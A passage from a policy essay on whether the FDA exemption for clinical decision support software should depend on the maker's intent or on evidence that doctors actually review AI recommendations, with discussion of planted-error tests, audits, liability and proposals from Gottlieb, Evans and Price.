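For drafted notes and letters, the software can compare its draft with the version the doctor signs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis that made this comparison. Thirty-one physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes. In the 960 notes with usable editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of these notes unchanged.

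The physician at 69.3% was not necessarily reviewing more carefully than the one at 1.9%. The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors, and heavier editing did not always go with more reported errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words, far more than the family doctors or internists, yet they reported no errors in the 26 drafts they rated. They were probably fixing style or adding things they like to have in a note. Conversely, one of the most dangerous errors in the pilot was a statement that a patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. A doctor could correct that by changing a few words, which would barely affect the percentage of words changed in a long note.

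Taylor and colleagues propose tracking changes in the share of notes that physicians leave unedited or edit heavily, as an early sign that their vigilance is changing. This is a more modest and better use of the data. If a doctor used to leave 10% of her notes untouched and now leaves 60%, someone can check whether the drafts have improved or she has stopped reading them.

A cheaper method is to ask doctors how much they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% of the 141 who used AI scribes said they corrected nearly all the documentation, while 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. These differences may come from the software and the doctors' standards as much as from how carefully they checked, and people tend to overstate their diligence.

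### Opening the stated basis

If a doctor has to click to see the studies behind a recommendation, the program can record whether she did. This measure fits Criterion 4 more closely than the other measures do because it concerns the basis of the recommendation. The exemption is based on the assumption that doctors will use the explanations to review recommendations. If nobody in a clinic opens the studies all year, that assumption is probably wrong there.

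However, an experienced doctor may not open the guideline because she knows it by heart, and a doctor who opens it may not read it. FDA also advises developers to put the most relevant information first and make further detail available as appropriate. In a program built that way, the doctor may find all she needs without clicking, and the log would wrongly suggest that she hadn't used the explanation. Even a doctor who reads the basis for a recommendation may miss an error in it, as Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment showed.

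### Planted errors

In a planted-error test, someone mixes wrong recommendations in with the real ones and counts how many of the wrong ones the doctor rejects. The Dutch authority calls this "mystery-shopping" and suggests repeating it regularly. The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI, lists it as an option.

Such a test could distinguish between the two explanations for clinic B's behaviour. If its doctors choose a drug before opening the program, they should spot a planted error even in four seconds. If they approve whatever appears, they will miss nearly all the planted errors. The test must also include recommendations known to be correct, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

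Suppose a clinic's doctors catch 40 of 50 planted errors. Their measured detection rate is 80%, but chance affects which errors they happened to notice, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A standard way to express this is Wilson's 95% interval. With *n* planted errors, a measured rate *p* and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

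For 40 out of 50, this gives (0.838 ± 0.117)/1.077, or about 67% to 89%. The interval narrows slowly as the test gets larger.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 250 | 200 | 75% to 84% |

A pass mark would produce some unfair results. If a regulator required clinics to catch at least 75% of 50 planted errors, a clinic that catches 80% of errors in the long run would still fail nearly one time in five.

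Small clinics would find it harder to measure review by planting errors. A clinic that handles 20 antibiotic recommendations a day and plants one error in every 100 would need 250 working days, about a year, to plant 50 errors. By then, some of the doctors may have left and the maker may have updated the program. The clinic could plant errors more often, but that might make the doctors more suspicious. Even at one in 100, a program that is already wrong in 1% of cases would seem to be wrong twice as often. The clinic might welcome the extra alertness, but it would not have measured how well the doctors review recommendations under normal conditions.

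The formula also assumes that each error has the same independent chance of being caught. If five doctors each receive ten planted errors, four could catch all ten while the fifth catches none. The clinic's rate would be 80%, but review would not protect the fifth doctor's patients. Reporting each doctor's result separately would reveal this, but the interval for each would be very wide.

Doctors' ability to catch rare, serious errors is the hardest to test. If only three of the 50 planted errors could kill someone, doctors could catch all three even if their true detection rate were as low as 44%. To show with 95% confidence that doctors miss fewer than 5% of such errors, a tester would need to plant about 60 of them, and the doctors would have to catch every one. No small clinic could do that in live care. Pooling results from many clinics would give a regulator a good estimate for the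 program but not for any one clinic.

The choice of planted errors matters as much as the number. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) found that stricter security settings made face recognition software produce fewer false matches, but that people found the remaining ones harder to detect. Improvements to medical software may likewise remove the errors that a doctor would have noticed anyway. A test that uses obvious mistakes, such as recommending penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy to it, may therefore overstate how well doctors catch the errors the software actually makes. The software's own past errors would make better test material, if records of them exist.

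### Audit by independent clinicians

An independent clinician can take a random sample of finished cases, decide what she would have done and compare her answer with the program's and the doctor's. This has the advantage of using real errors. Ideally she would give her answer before seeing theirs, since auditors can also be swayed by a colleague or a computer. Experts also disagree, so an audit needs a way to settle disputes.

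The largest recent example is the LungIMPACT trial of AI for chest X-rays. Its paper, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, reports 26,505 expert reviews, covering 94% of the cases in which the AI and the person reporting the X-ray disagreed. The investigators knew of only a few definite errors by reporters. But doctors later diagnosed cancer in some patients whose positive AI finding the reporter had dismissed, and the investigators want to study those cases in detail.

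That design is good at finding wrong overrides, but it can't find rubber-stamping. When a doctor accepts the software's mistake, the two agree, so an audit of disagreements misses the case. A regulator looking for unread approvals would have to sample the agreements, which takes a lot of work when the software is accurate. If a program is wrong in 1% of cases, an auditor needs to examine about 5,000 cases to find 50 real errors. At five minutes each, that takes more than 400 hours, much longer than planting 50 errors.

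Hospitals have started to check AI drafts, but not in a way that measures how well physicians review them. At Davis, the physicians rated 5.3% of the 356 drafts as containing an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Recording an assessment took a median of 38 seconds, yet most physicians completed fewer than the 20 requested. Taylor and colleagues did not report how many of the errors remained in the signed notes, which a regulator would want to know. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol, goes further by having the treating physician complete a form for every AI-written discharge document and sort any errors into seven categories. But physicians can record only the errors they notice, so the forms don't show how many they miss. No published hospital audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to give a detection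 rate for decision support in ordinary care.

### Testing before sale

Testing a program before sale avoids most of the practical problems, because the patients can be fictitious and the maker can recruit enough clinicians. FDA already says that some developers may need usability testing to show that their software meets Criterion 4. The value of such a test depends largely on what the testers ask people to do.

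Adaptamed (2024) describes a usability test of an electronic health record. Each participant had used the product before and spent 15 minutes alone with an administrator, receiving tasks one at a time. One task was to override a recommendation for a contraindicated medication. This can show that the override button works and that users can find it, but not whether they would have noticed the contraindication themselves, because they learned of it from the task.

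A test of independent review would need to include errors that participants aren't warned about. Clinicians might work through 30 cases at the pace of a normal clinic, with interruptions, and three of the software's recommendations would be wrong. With 40 clinicians, there would be 120 chances to catch an error. If they caught 72, the detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 68%, or wider if some clinicians were much better than others. The participants should include people who dislike the software or are new to it. The Davis physicians were volunteers and early adopters, which Taylor and colleagues acknowledge could have biased their results.

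Industry tried to set its own standard in August 2017, a few months before FDA's first draft guidance. The CDS Coalition, the trade group that later petitioned FDA, published voluntary guidelines for keeping clinicians central to the decision. According to Comstock's *CDS Coalition drops voluntary guidelines for unregulated clinical decision support software*, they cover "medium-risk" software, which falls between the high-risk products that FDA would regulate and those unlikely to hurt anyone. The developer asks whether the software is transparent about how it reaches recommendations, whether the intended user knows enough to decide without it, and whether the user has enough time to reflect. If the software substantially takes over the decision, the developer should do more validation than usual.

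The second and third questions nearly capture what makes review possible in practice, and FDA's guidance covers the second in less detail. But the developer answers all three about its own product, and Comstock describes no requirement to measure anyone's review. The Coalition was open about its motive, with its leader, the lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Industry coalition finalizes clinical decision support guidelines aimed at self-regulation* as saying that adequate self-regulation would make FDA less likely to expand its oversight. The group was looking for another organisation to keep the guidelines up to date. For machine learning, where transparency is hardest, it advised developers to explain what they could and reveal their data sources when possible.

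### Monitoring in use

The results of even a good test before sale will go out of date. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, Price (2026) explains that the same program can perform differently with other patients or in other workplaces, and typically gets worse with time. When the coronavirus pandemic changed who was in hospital, programs that predicted sepsis became much less accurate. Clinicians' habits can change too. A doctor who read every explanation during a usability test may have stopped reading them a year later, because the program was nearly always right.

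Injury reports are a poor way to tell whether people actually review the software's recommendations. FDA's adverse event database, as Price describes it, covers only regulated devices. In one study of the reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023, 98% concerned five devices, and most described the problem only as a malfunction. Another study found that problems with human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm patients as the technical faults that make up most of the reports. Approving a wrong recommendation without reading it would be a problem with human use.

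A pre-sale test shows whether ordinary clinicians can catch the program's errors under realistic conditions, but only monitoring can show whether the doctors in clinic B actually catch them. It would make sense to use cheap logs in every clinic, mainly to choose which clinics to examine with planted errors or an audit.

### How people would game the measures

Once a measure has legal consequences, people will try to satisfy it in the easiest way. If the rule requires 30 seconds per recommendation, doctors can leave the screen open while they do something else. If it requires edits, they can change "start" to "begin". If it requires them to open the explanation, they can click on it without reading it.

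A quota for rejections could hurt patients. Suppose clinics had to reject at least 5% of a program's recommendations to prove that their doctors were reviewing them. If the program were right 99% of the time, only 10 in every 1,000 recommendations would be wrong, but doctors would have to reject 50, including at least 40 correct ones.

Planted errors are harder to game, since the simplest way to catch them is to look for errors. But doctors may learn to recognise the planted ones, especially if the tester reuses them, and may warn each other. A vendor running its own test could choose easy errors, and a hospital could tell its staff the week of the test.

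### Watching the reviewers

Monitoring reviewers' judgement can also damage it. The Dutch authority describes public employment offices in Poland, where staff learned from a handbook that the system would record any change they made. They rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes. A doctor who knows that her manager counts overrides may decide it is safer to agree with the computer, particularly if she must justify rejections but not approvals.

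The authority says that organisations should not punish reviewers for mistakes, but should still be able to assess the quality of their work. Doing both is difficult. Individual results could go only to the doctor concerned, with a combined figure published for the clinic, but that figure would not identify the doctor who caught none of her ten planted errors. A hospital might reasonably keep a doctor's first results confidential, offer training or a lighter workload, and take further action only if the problem continued. Doctors will probably find this easier to accept if the monitoring also covers the clinic's own decisions, such as how many patients it books per hour.

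### Planting errors in live care

If a doctor misses a planted error in live care, a patient could receive the wrong drug. The software could prevent this by blocking the prescription as soon as she approves it and displaying a notice that the error was a test. But she may already have told the patient what to take, or otherwise acted on the advice, before approving the prescription. The software would also have to replace the false recommendation with a correct one immediately.

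Fictitious patients would avoid this problem for a radiologist reading scans remotely or a doctor working through a queue of repeat prescriptions. They would not work in clinic B, where the doctor has just met the patient, so testing her would mean showing her wrong advice about a real person. That is very hard to justify for urgent or dangerous treatments when a simulation could test the same skill.

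A gentler method, which the Dutch authority also suggests, is to withhold the recommendation in some cases and ask the doctor to decide alone. The clinic can compare her choice with the program's. Nobody gets false advice, and the doctor keeps practising making decisions herself. However, this only measures her independent judgement, which even a good doctor may stop using when an answer is already on the screen. With any of these methods, the clinic could tell patients and staff in general terms that it tests its reviewers, without saying when.

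### Who keeps the logs, and who pays?

At Davis, the scribe's vendor calculated the editing figures. Because of technical problems, the hospital could get note-level data for only 960 of the 7,545 notes, and none for some specialties. These problems were unintentional, but a vendor at risk of losing a legal exemption would have less reason to fix them quickly. Hospitals should therefore keep their own copies of the raw logs, including each recommendation and the doctor's final decision.

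For decisions covered by data protection law, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) already has a toolkit that tells organisations to log each override with the reasons, set sample sizes and acceptable error rates for their tests, and report the results to senior managers. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, the ICO's draft guidance also requires records of how and when humans were involved, and says that spot checks can't replace review of every decision. A regulator could still use spot checks to find out whether that review was real.

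Hospitals have little financial reason to do any of this. Price notes that insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring, so poorer health systems may be unable to afford it and richer ones may not bother. Under an actual-review test, makers would be the obvious ones to charge, because an exemption saves them the cost of device regulation. But a maker that paid for the tests should not choose the errors. Price reports that the Coalition for Health AI has proposed a national network of laboratories to test programs and then monitor them in different settings. Such a laboratory could keep a secret stock of realistic errors and run the same test in many clinics. Makers would pay a fee and hospitals would keep the logs, though someone would still have to pay for the doctors' time.

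## Should an exemption depend on the designer's intent or on what reviewers do?

The two tests give the same result for most software. A program fails both if its maker wants doctors to follow it blindly, and passes both if doctors question it as its maker intended. The results could differ for clinic B, where the maker sincerely expects the doctors to review the program's output but they may not be doing so.

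The intent test has organised defenders, including software companies, free-market groups and some legal scholars. Hardly anyone seems to defend a pure actual-review test for device status. The best arguments for it come from writers who doubt that human review protects patients, but most of them would rather shift responsibility to institutions than reclassify products.

### The maker's side

A company has to know whether its program is a device before seeing how doctors use it, because registration, quality systems and any premarket review come before the first sale. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), from a libertarian think tank, adds that uncertainty hurts small firms most, since they can't afford to keep reinterpreting guidance or to redesign a product late in development. Some developers respond by leaving out useful features, such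 as time-sensitive alerts.

But the uncertainty that Reason Foundation describes arose under an intent test. Developers still have to guess whether FDA will find a prediction too urgent, or decide that only one option is "clinically appropriate". A rule can also take later events into account without unfairly surprising developers. They already sell exempt software even though FDA can withdraw the exclusion by final order. They can fairly ask for notice, time to respond, and no penalty for the period before the status changed.

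It also seems unfair to impose a manufacturer's duties on a company because its customer is understaffed. The antibiotic program's maker can write a clear explanation, but it can't hire another doctor for clinic B or shorten the queue there.

Makers do have some influence over their customers, though, because they choose the default settings, train the staff, write the contracts and can refuse to switch on bulk approval. Doctors also have limited control over the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review article, points out that an endoscopist may be unable to inspect the training data, modify an update, or detect alone that the patients no longer resemble those the software learned from. If makers aren't responsible for the review because they don't control it, the same reasoning should partly excuse doctors from responsibility for the software.

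Under an actual-review test, the same program could be a device in one clinic and not in another. This would be odd, because FDA authorises products, not installations. The maker would need clearance to sell to the first clinic but not to the second, and might not learn which was which until a year after delivery. The program could also stop being a device in the first clinic if it hired two more doctors and they had time to review the output.

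The law already treats identical programs differently, since one that advises patients is a device and one that advises doctors may not be. But that depends on the audience the maker chose, so the maker can predict the program's status. A regulator could avoid the absurdity of a product's status varying between clinics by looking at how users behave across all the maker's customers. Clinic A might then pay more for its software because of what happens in clinics like B. The argument therefore seems decisive against a test applied clinic by clinic, but much weaker against one applied to the product as a whole.

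### Medical practice and professional speech

If device status depended on how well doctors reviewed recommendations, FDA would have to judge doctors' work, which is traditionally the states' job. This objection is stronger as policy than as constitutional law. Evans (2024), in *FDA Regulation of Physicians' Professional Speech*, notes that courts have been unreceptive to the claim that the Constitution reserves the regulation of medical practice to the states. Congress has also loosened its own limits on FDA. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that FDA could ban a device entirely but could not ban one particular use of a device it left on the market. Congress gave FDA the power to ban particular uses in a December 2022 spending bill.

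Evans regards the change as repealing a pillar of physicians' autonomy. Even so, banning one use of a device is very different from checking how attentively a doctor carries out a permitted use. A state medical board is probably better placed to check that, because it can look at the patient's file and question the doctor.

Evans argues that the real constitutional limit is freedom of speech. A doctor's advice to her patient is speech, and in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices that California required in pregnancy centres, the Supreme Court was not persuaded that professional speech is exempt from ordinary First Amendment rules. The First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. Evans therefore argues that when the government restricts the information software may give a doctor, it restricts what she can tell her patient. The government must then show, with more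 than speculation, that the harm it fears is real and that the restriction would materially reduce it.

Evans's article criticized FDA's 2022 guidance, which classified much software as a device because of the kinds of data it used. The article does not discuss an actual-review test, but its argument could extend to one. Suppose careless approvals in clinic B turned the antibiotic program into a device, and its maker withdrew it instead of seeking clearance. The doctors in clinic A would lose recommendations they had been reading and using.

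FDA does not seem to accept the premise. *Regulating Information as Medicine* (2024), a symposium abstract that argues along similar lines to Evans, reports that the agency dismissed *NIFLA* as "inapposite" in its rule on laboratory-developed tests. And a doctor who signs a recommendation without reading it is hardly using information to form her advice, so a rule aimed only at unread approvals would restrict little professional judgement. It is difficult to limit the rule's effects to those approvals, because if the maker responds by withdrawing the product, doctors who do read the recommendations lose it too.

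The evidence of automation bias has also improved. Evans called FDA's worry about it "pure conjecture" because the guidance identified no clinical studies of how often it affects real physicians. FDA could now cite several controlled experiments in which wrong advice made doctors less accurate. But few of them took place in ordinary care, the setting Evans asks about, so a court applying Evans's standard might still want more evidence.

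### Gottlieb's case for judging the presentation

Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, would judge software by how it presents its analysis to clinicians, not by how they then use it. In a February 2025 article that AEI carries, he argues that Congress intended this. In his view, a tool that adds to the information a clinician has and doesn't diagnose or treat autonomously should not need FDA review before sale.

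The article is most persuasive where Gottlieb objects to classifying a tool as a device because its analysis is so capable that clinicians are likely to accept it in full. Clinicians accept an analysis partly because it is right, so a regulator who followed that reasoning would regulate the best programs most strictly. An actual-review test that relied on acceptance rates would have the same defect.

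Gottlieb also fears that a single AI function could turn an entire electronic medical record system into a device. That fear looks exaggerated, because FDA assesses each function separately. Gottlieb is more reasonably concerned about missing features, since many companies have limited what their record software does to avoid device regulation. Gottlieb cites a study in which ChatGPT-4 reasoned better than the participating physicians, yet physicians who could use it did not make significantly better decisions, partly because it was in a portal separate from the patient's record.

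That study both supports and complicates Gottlieb's argument. Better integration might well have raised the physicians' scores. But the physicians had access to a system that reasoned better than they did and evidently took little of its good advice, which is a reason to doubt the reviewer as well as the portal.

Companies can also easily change how their software presents an answer. The antibiotic program could put its answer under the heading "for your consideration" and still influence a doctor who looks at it for four seconds just as much. Gottlieb's proposal would also have FDA set criteria for how companies design and validate these tools, then use evidence from practice to verify that they improve medical decisions. That is more oversight than non-device software gets today, and it would require data from clinics, which FDA has no regular way of collecting for products outside its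 jurisdiction.

Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, would resolve the dispute by having FDA oversee all AI tools used in care. In an interview for Craven's *Gottlieb* (2025), a news report on the article, he said this was needed because researchers know so little about how AI affects clinicians' decisions. He also expects companies to benefit, since doctors and patients would have more confidence in products whose data FDA had reviewed. That may be true of a large company with data to show, but a small one that can't afford the review would probably disagree.

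### What happens to the patient

The patient gets the drug that the doctor signs for, regardless of what the software's designer intended. If doctors at one clinic catch most of the program's errors and doctors at another catch none, the designer's intent can't explain the difference, because it is the same for both. Patients also seem to want the review to be real. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered an endoscopist's oversight of AI necessary.

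Doctors who catch more of an AI's errors do not necessarily leave patients better off, because they may also reject enough of its good advice to cancel the gain. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, makes the broader point that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people with access to the same systems. The article concedes that such tasks don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

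Anyone who cares mainly about harm therefore has reason to count the errors that remain after review, not just check whether a review took place. An intent test and an actual-review test are both proxies for safety. The actual-review test is the better proxy when the software is often wrong, because review then has more errors to catch. Nobody outside the company is required to check how often exempt software is wrong, so a regulator can't assume that it is accurate.

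### Paper safeguards

An intent test also makes it easy to promise a review. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. In Green's reading, none defined what makes a review "meaningful", and some let nominal human involvement exempt a decision from the rules for automated decisions. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies give agencies a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and help vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm. The people overseeing government algorithms may have less training and independence than doctors, but a software company that writes "the clinician decides" on a label has much the same incentive as an agency that adds an official's signature.

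Defenders of the intent test can reply that a label doesn't settle a product's objective intent, and that FDA expects the maker to disclose the product's inputs, methods and validation. Evans, who supports the statute, finds that expectation too weak. Under the 2022 guidance, a developer's recommended disclosures could describe a program as using "AI/ML techniques". If the program is a deep neural network, a doctor would learn almost nothing from that about the basis for a recommendation. Evans concludes that FDA set a more lenient standard than Congress did, so black-box software that Congress wanted regulated could escape regulation, and developers had less reason to make their programs explainable. FDA's 2026 revision mentions the same techniques in much the same way, so the criticism still applies.

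This complaint is about how FDA applies the intent test, and FDA could address it without examining what clinics do. A test of actual review would not eliminate safeguards that exist only on paper either, because a clinic that needs evidence of review can produce clicks and edits as easily as a maker can produce disclaimers.

### Blame without control

A nominal reviewer may also be blamed when the software fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

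One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Management had also put off repairing a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

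*Clinician in the loop*, a 2026 BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues, describes a smaller version of this predicament. A specialist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it takes more work and exposes her to more risk, because she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already at the limits of their time and attention.

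Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in a Lancet viewpoint, *Who's really in the loop?*, which Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises for the network Healthcare Information For All. They call human oversight symbolic, because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce it to cursory approval. They also argue that an individual reviewer is badly placed to detect some harms, such as errors that fall mainly on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. A doctor who sees one patient at a time may find nothing wrong with any single recommendation. This is an objection to both tests, because she would not see the pattern even if the designer intended careful review and she carried it out.

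Elish applies the idea to public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and notes that not every automated system produces a scapegoat. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while showing the technician that it had delivered no dose. People blamed the manufacturer, partly because the technician had no way of knowing about the fault. The US exemption may make it easier to blame the doctor. A maker that satisfies Criterion 4 shows her the basis for each recommendation, so after an accident it can say that she could have known about the error.

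A test based on what reviewers actually do would protect the clinician only if an inadequate review shifted some of the responsibility to the software's maker or the clinic. Otherwise, a log showing that she approved a prescription in four seconds would help the patient's lawyer make a case against her.

Liability also affects what makers want to find out. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, observe that software regulated by FDA seemingly has the status of a medical product, and injured patients can sue over defective products. Staying outside device law may therefore spare a company some lawsuits as well as FDA's requirements. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, notes that the doctor carries legal exposure that the manufacturer often disclaims. A maker in that position gains little by discovering that its customers don't review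 its software's output. The doctor has a strong reason to review it, but legal exposure doesn't give her more time to do so.

### Proof that typical users can review

One compromise keeps the intent test but makes the maker prove that review is possible. Evans and Ossorio's reading of the statute comes close to this. RAPS's *FDA's Regulation of CDS Software* quotes them as saying that the vendor must intend the software to explain itself in terms that a clinician could "understand, interrogate, and possibly reject". *Regulating Information as Medicine* asks for criteria to decide when AI is explainable enough for that. Green would require government agencies to have empirical evidence that a proposed form of human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and FDA could require the same evidence from software makers. To qualify for the exemption, makers would have to do the usability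 testing that FDA now suggests "in some cases", and the tests would include some deliberately wrong recommendations.

This would address the maker's complaints about predictability and control, since the maker could run the test before the first sale with clinicians it had recruited itself. The antibiotic program would have the same status in both clinics. If ordinary doctors couldn't follow its explanations, it would lose the exemption in both, and FDA's review would give clinic B's patients some of the protection that their doctors don't provide. If the trial doctors did well, the program would stay exempt and clinic B could go on as before, because the test is good at detecting bad explanations but can't detect whether doctors in practice read the good ones.

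The regulator would also have to decide how fast the trial doctors should work. Almost any program would fail at clinic B's four seconds per recommendation, but a pass with ten quiet minutes per case would prove little about a busy clinic. The label could state how long a proper review took in the trial, so that a clinic would at least know when it was allowing too little time.

Setting the pass mark is even harder. Given the detection rates in the published experiments, the exemption might shrink to almost nothing if FDA required reviewers to catch 75% of a program's mistakes. If FDA required only 30%, it would certify programs as reviewable even when the typical reviewer misses most of their mistakes. A low mark might be acceptable for minor errors but not for dangerous ones, though it would be very odd to call the result independent review.

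### A presumption that usage data can rebut

Another approach is to trust the maker's stated intent until evidence from practice contradicts it. Evans reads the current statute in roughly this way, as presuming that software meeting the criteria is part of medical practice unless FDA withdraws the exclusion by final order. During the 2016 debate, Representative Frank Pallone said the provision would make it difficult for FDA to bring software back under its jurisdiction. Evans agrees and thinks the First Amendment requires it to be difficult.

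A reformed version would consider evidence of how doctors review recommendations as well as evidence of harm. If doctors in most clinics appeared from the logs to be approving recommendations unread, and tests with planted errors confirmed it, the maker would have to show otherwise or accept that its software is a device. Checking tools against evidence from practice, as Gottlieb proposes, could supply some of the data.

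If clinic B were the only careless customer, nothing would change for either clinic. If most clinics were like B, the presumption would no longer hold for any clinic, and the maker would owe device duties even for its sales to clinic A. The rule therefore addresses software that encourages careless use, but it doesn't help patients at a clinic that is careless when most others are not.

The main weakness of a test based on what reviewers do is that somebody has to collect the evidence. Evans points out that if there is no evidence either way, the party with the burden of proof loses, and here that is FDA. A maker that kept no logs would then be less likely to lose its exemption than one that did. Congress could fix this by making records a condition of the exemption. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a narrative review, already recommends that software record disagreements between clinicians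 and AI for quality review.

A maker that feared losing its exemption might also stop selling to overcrowded clinics. That would protect patients from unreviewed recommendations, but it could leave them with a tired doctor and no software, which may be worse. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries care for very large numbers of patients, so rules that assume a human is always available to review are unrealistic there. The same problem could arise in an understaffed American clinic. Giving the maker a fixed period to change the product or help its customers before device status took effect would be kinder and probably more effective.

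### Splitting the duties

The maker could instead be responsible for designing software that people can review, and the hospital or clinic for the review. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* both divide responsibility this way. Developers document and test the software; institutions evaluate it locally, monitor it and train staff; and clinicians apply its output to each patient. Reason Foundation starts from a very different political position but proposes a similar division, in which developers would disclose inputs and limitations, hospitals would validate the software locally and train staff, and clinicians would override it when necessary and report incidents.

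This approach is attractive because it gives each duty to someone who can perform it. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a paper by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that names four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. The maker is the main source of knowledge about the system. The clinic decides how much time the doctor has and whether she can disagree without getting into trouble. Her ability to intervene depends on both, because the maker has to provide a way to override the system and the clinic has to let her use it.

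This is the only compromise that treats the two clinics differently without changing the program's status. Clinic A would be complying. Clinic B would have to show that its doctors reach their own decisions before opening the software, or give them more time, or stop using the software. European data protection law already works roughly like this for decisions that significantly affect people.

In the United States it is less clear who would enforce the clinic's half. Reason Foundation suggests using Medicare's conditions of participation, which hospitals must meet to receive Medicare payments, but it wants the framework to be voluntary. Those conditions also don't generally apply to an ordinary doctor's office, and clinic B may well be one. States could pass their own laws to fill the gap, but the rules would then vary from one state to the next.

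A badly drafted split could leave the doctor no better off than she is now. In Reason Foundation's list, the hospital validates and trains, the clinician overrides and reports, and nobody has a duty to give her enough time. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) observes that much governance already falls to the individual provider in the room, and a rule like this would add to it. Abulibdeh and colleagues would move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the software. If clinic B had to pay for the harm caused by approving recommendations unread, booking too many patients would cost it more. But that only works if someone discovers the harm, and a patient who recovers slowly on the wrong antibiotic seldom knows that a program chose it.

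Patients could also get the wrong drug even if everyone does their duty. Suppose the program is wrong in 5% of cases and its explanations are clear. Clinic B now gives its doctors two minutes to review each recommendation, and they catch 60% of the errors. Even if they never reject good advice, 2 in every 100 patients get the wrong drug, though the maker, the clinic and the doctors have broken no rules. A device regulator might have asked about the 5% error rate before the program went on sale.

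## Could regulation stop relying on the human reviewer?

A regulator that doubts that the reviewer will catch errors could assess the software as if every error reached the patient. It would consider how often the software is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the antibiotic program is wrong in 5% of cases, and the usual result is a second course of tablets. Another program sets insulin doses and is wrong in 0.1% of cases, but a wrong dose could kill someone. The insulin program would need much stronger evidence, even though it errs fifty times less often.

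The regulator would treat the antibiotic program the same way in clinics A and B, because a program's status would not depend on the designer's intent or the doctors' habits. But the regulator would have to measure the software's errors properly.

### Price's case against relying on clinicians

Price makes this argument at length in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Emory Law Journal, 2025). FDA and accreditation laboratories can test a product centrally, and hospitals can test it on their own patients. The Regulatory Review's summary of the article, *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), explains that small or poorly funded hospitals often lack the staff for local testing and have to rely on their clinicians instead. Clinicians at these hospitals also tend to be the most rushed.

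Many clinicians also know little about how AI fails. Medical schools are starting to teach this, but Price, a professor at Michigan Law, told the school that many physicians trained before such teaching existed. Even with training, clinicians won't have more time, and Price expects automation bias to persist.

Part of Price's argument would hold even if specialists caught every error. AI could bring care to people who can't reach a specialist, but a program that does an ophthalmologist's work is of little use to them if an ophthalmologist has to check its answers. In a town without one, requiring expert review could leave patients worse off, because the alternative to unreviewed software may be no diagnosis at all.

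Price expects clinicians to remain in the loop in many settings for a long time, and wants regulators and hospitals to define their role. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking its accuracy. Price also wants hospitals to train clinicians to use the software and monitor how well clinicians and software perform together. In the longer term, Price wants developers to test their systems with minimal oversight by clinicians, including for places with little medical expertise. Once a product was on the market, experts would audit random samples of its output.

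The short-term advice is hard to fault, though it needs funding. The long-term plan depends on testing that can find the errors that matter. Price gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's physical environment. Tests at several hospitals could expose such a flaw, but FDA's current review doesn't guarantee that outsiders can see how widely a product works. In his later article on monitoring, Price cites a study of the 903 AI devices that FDA had authorised by August 2024. Performance was reported by sex for fewer than a third of them and by age for under a quarter.

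### Do doctors make good software worse?

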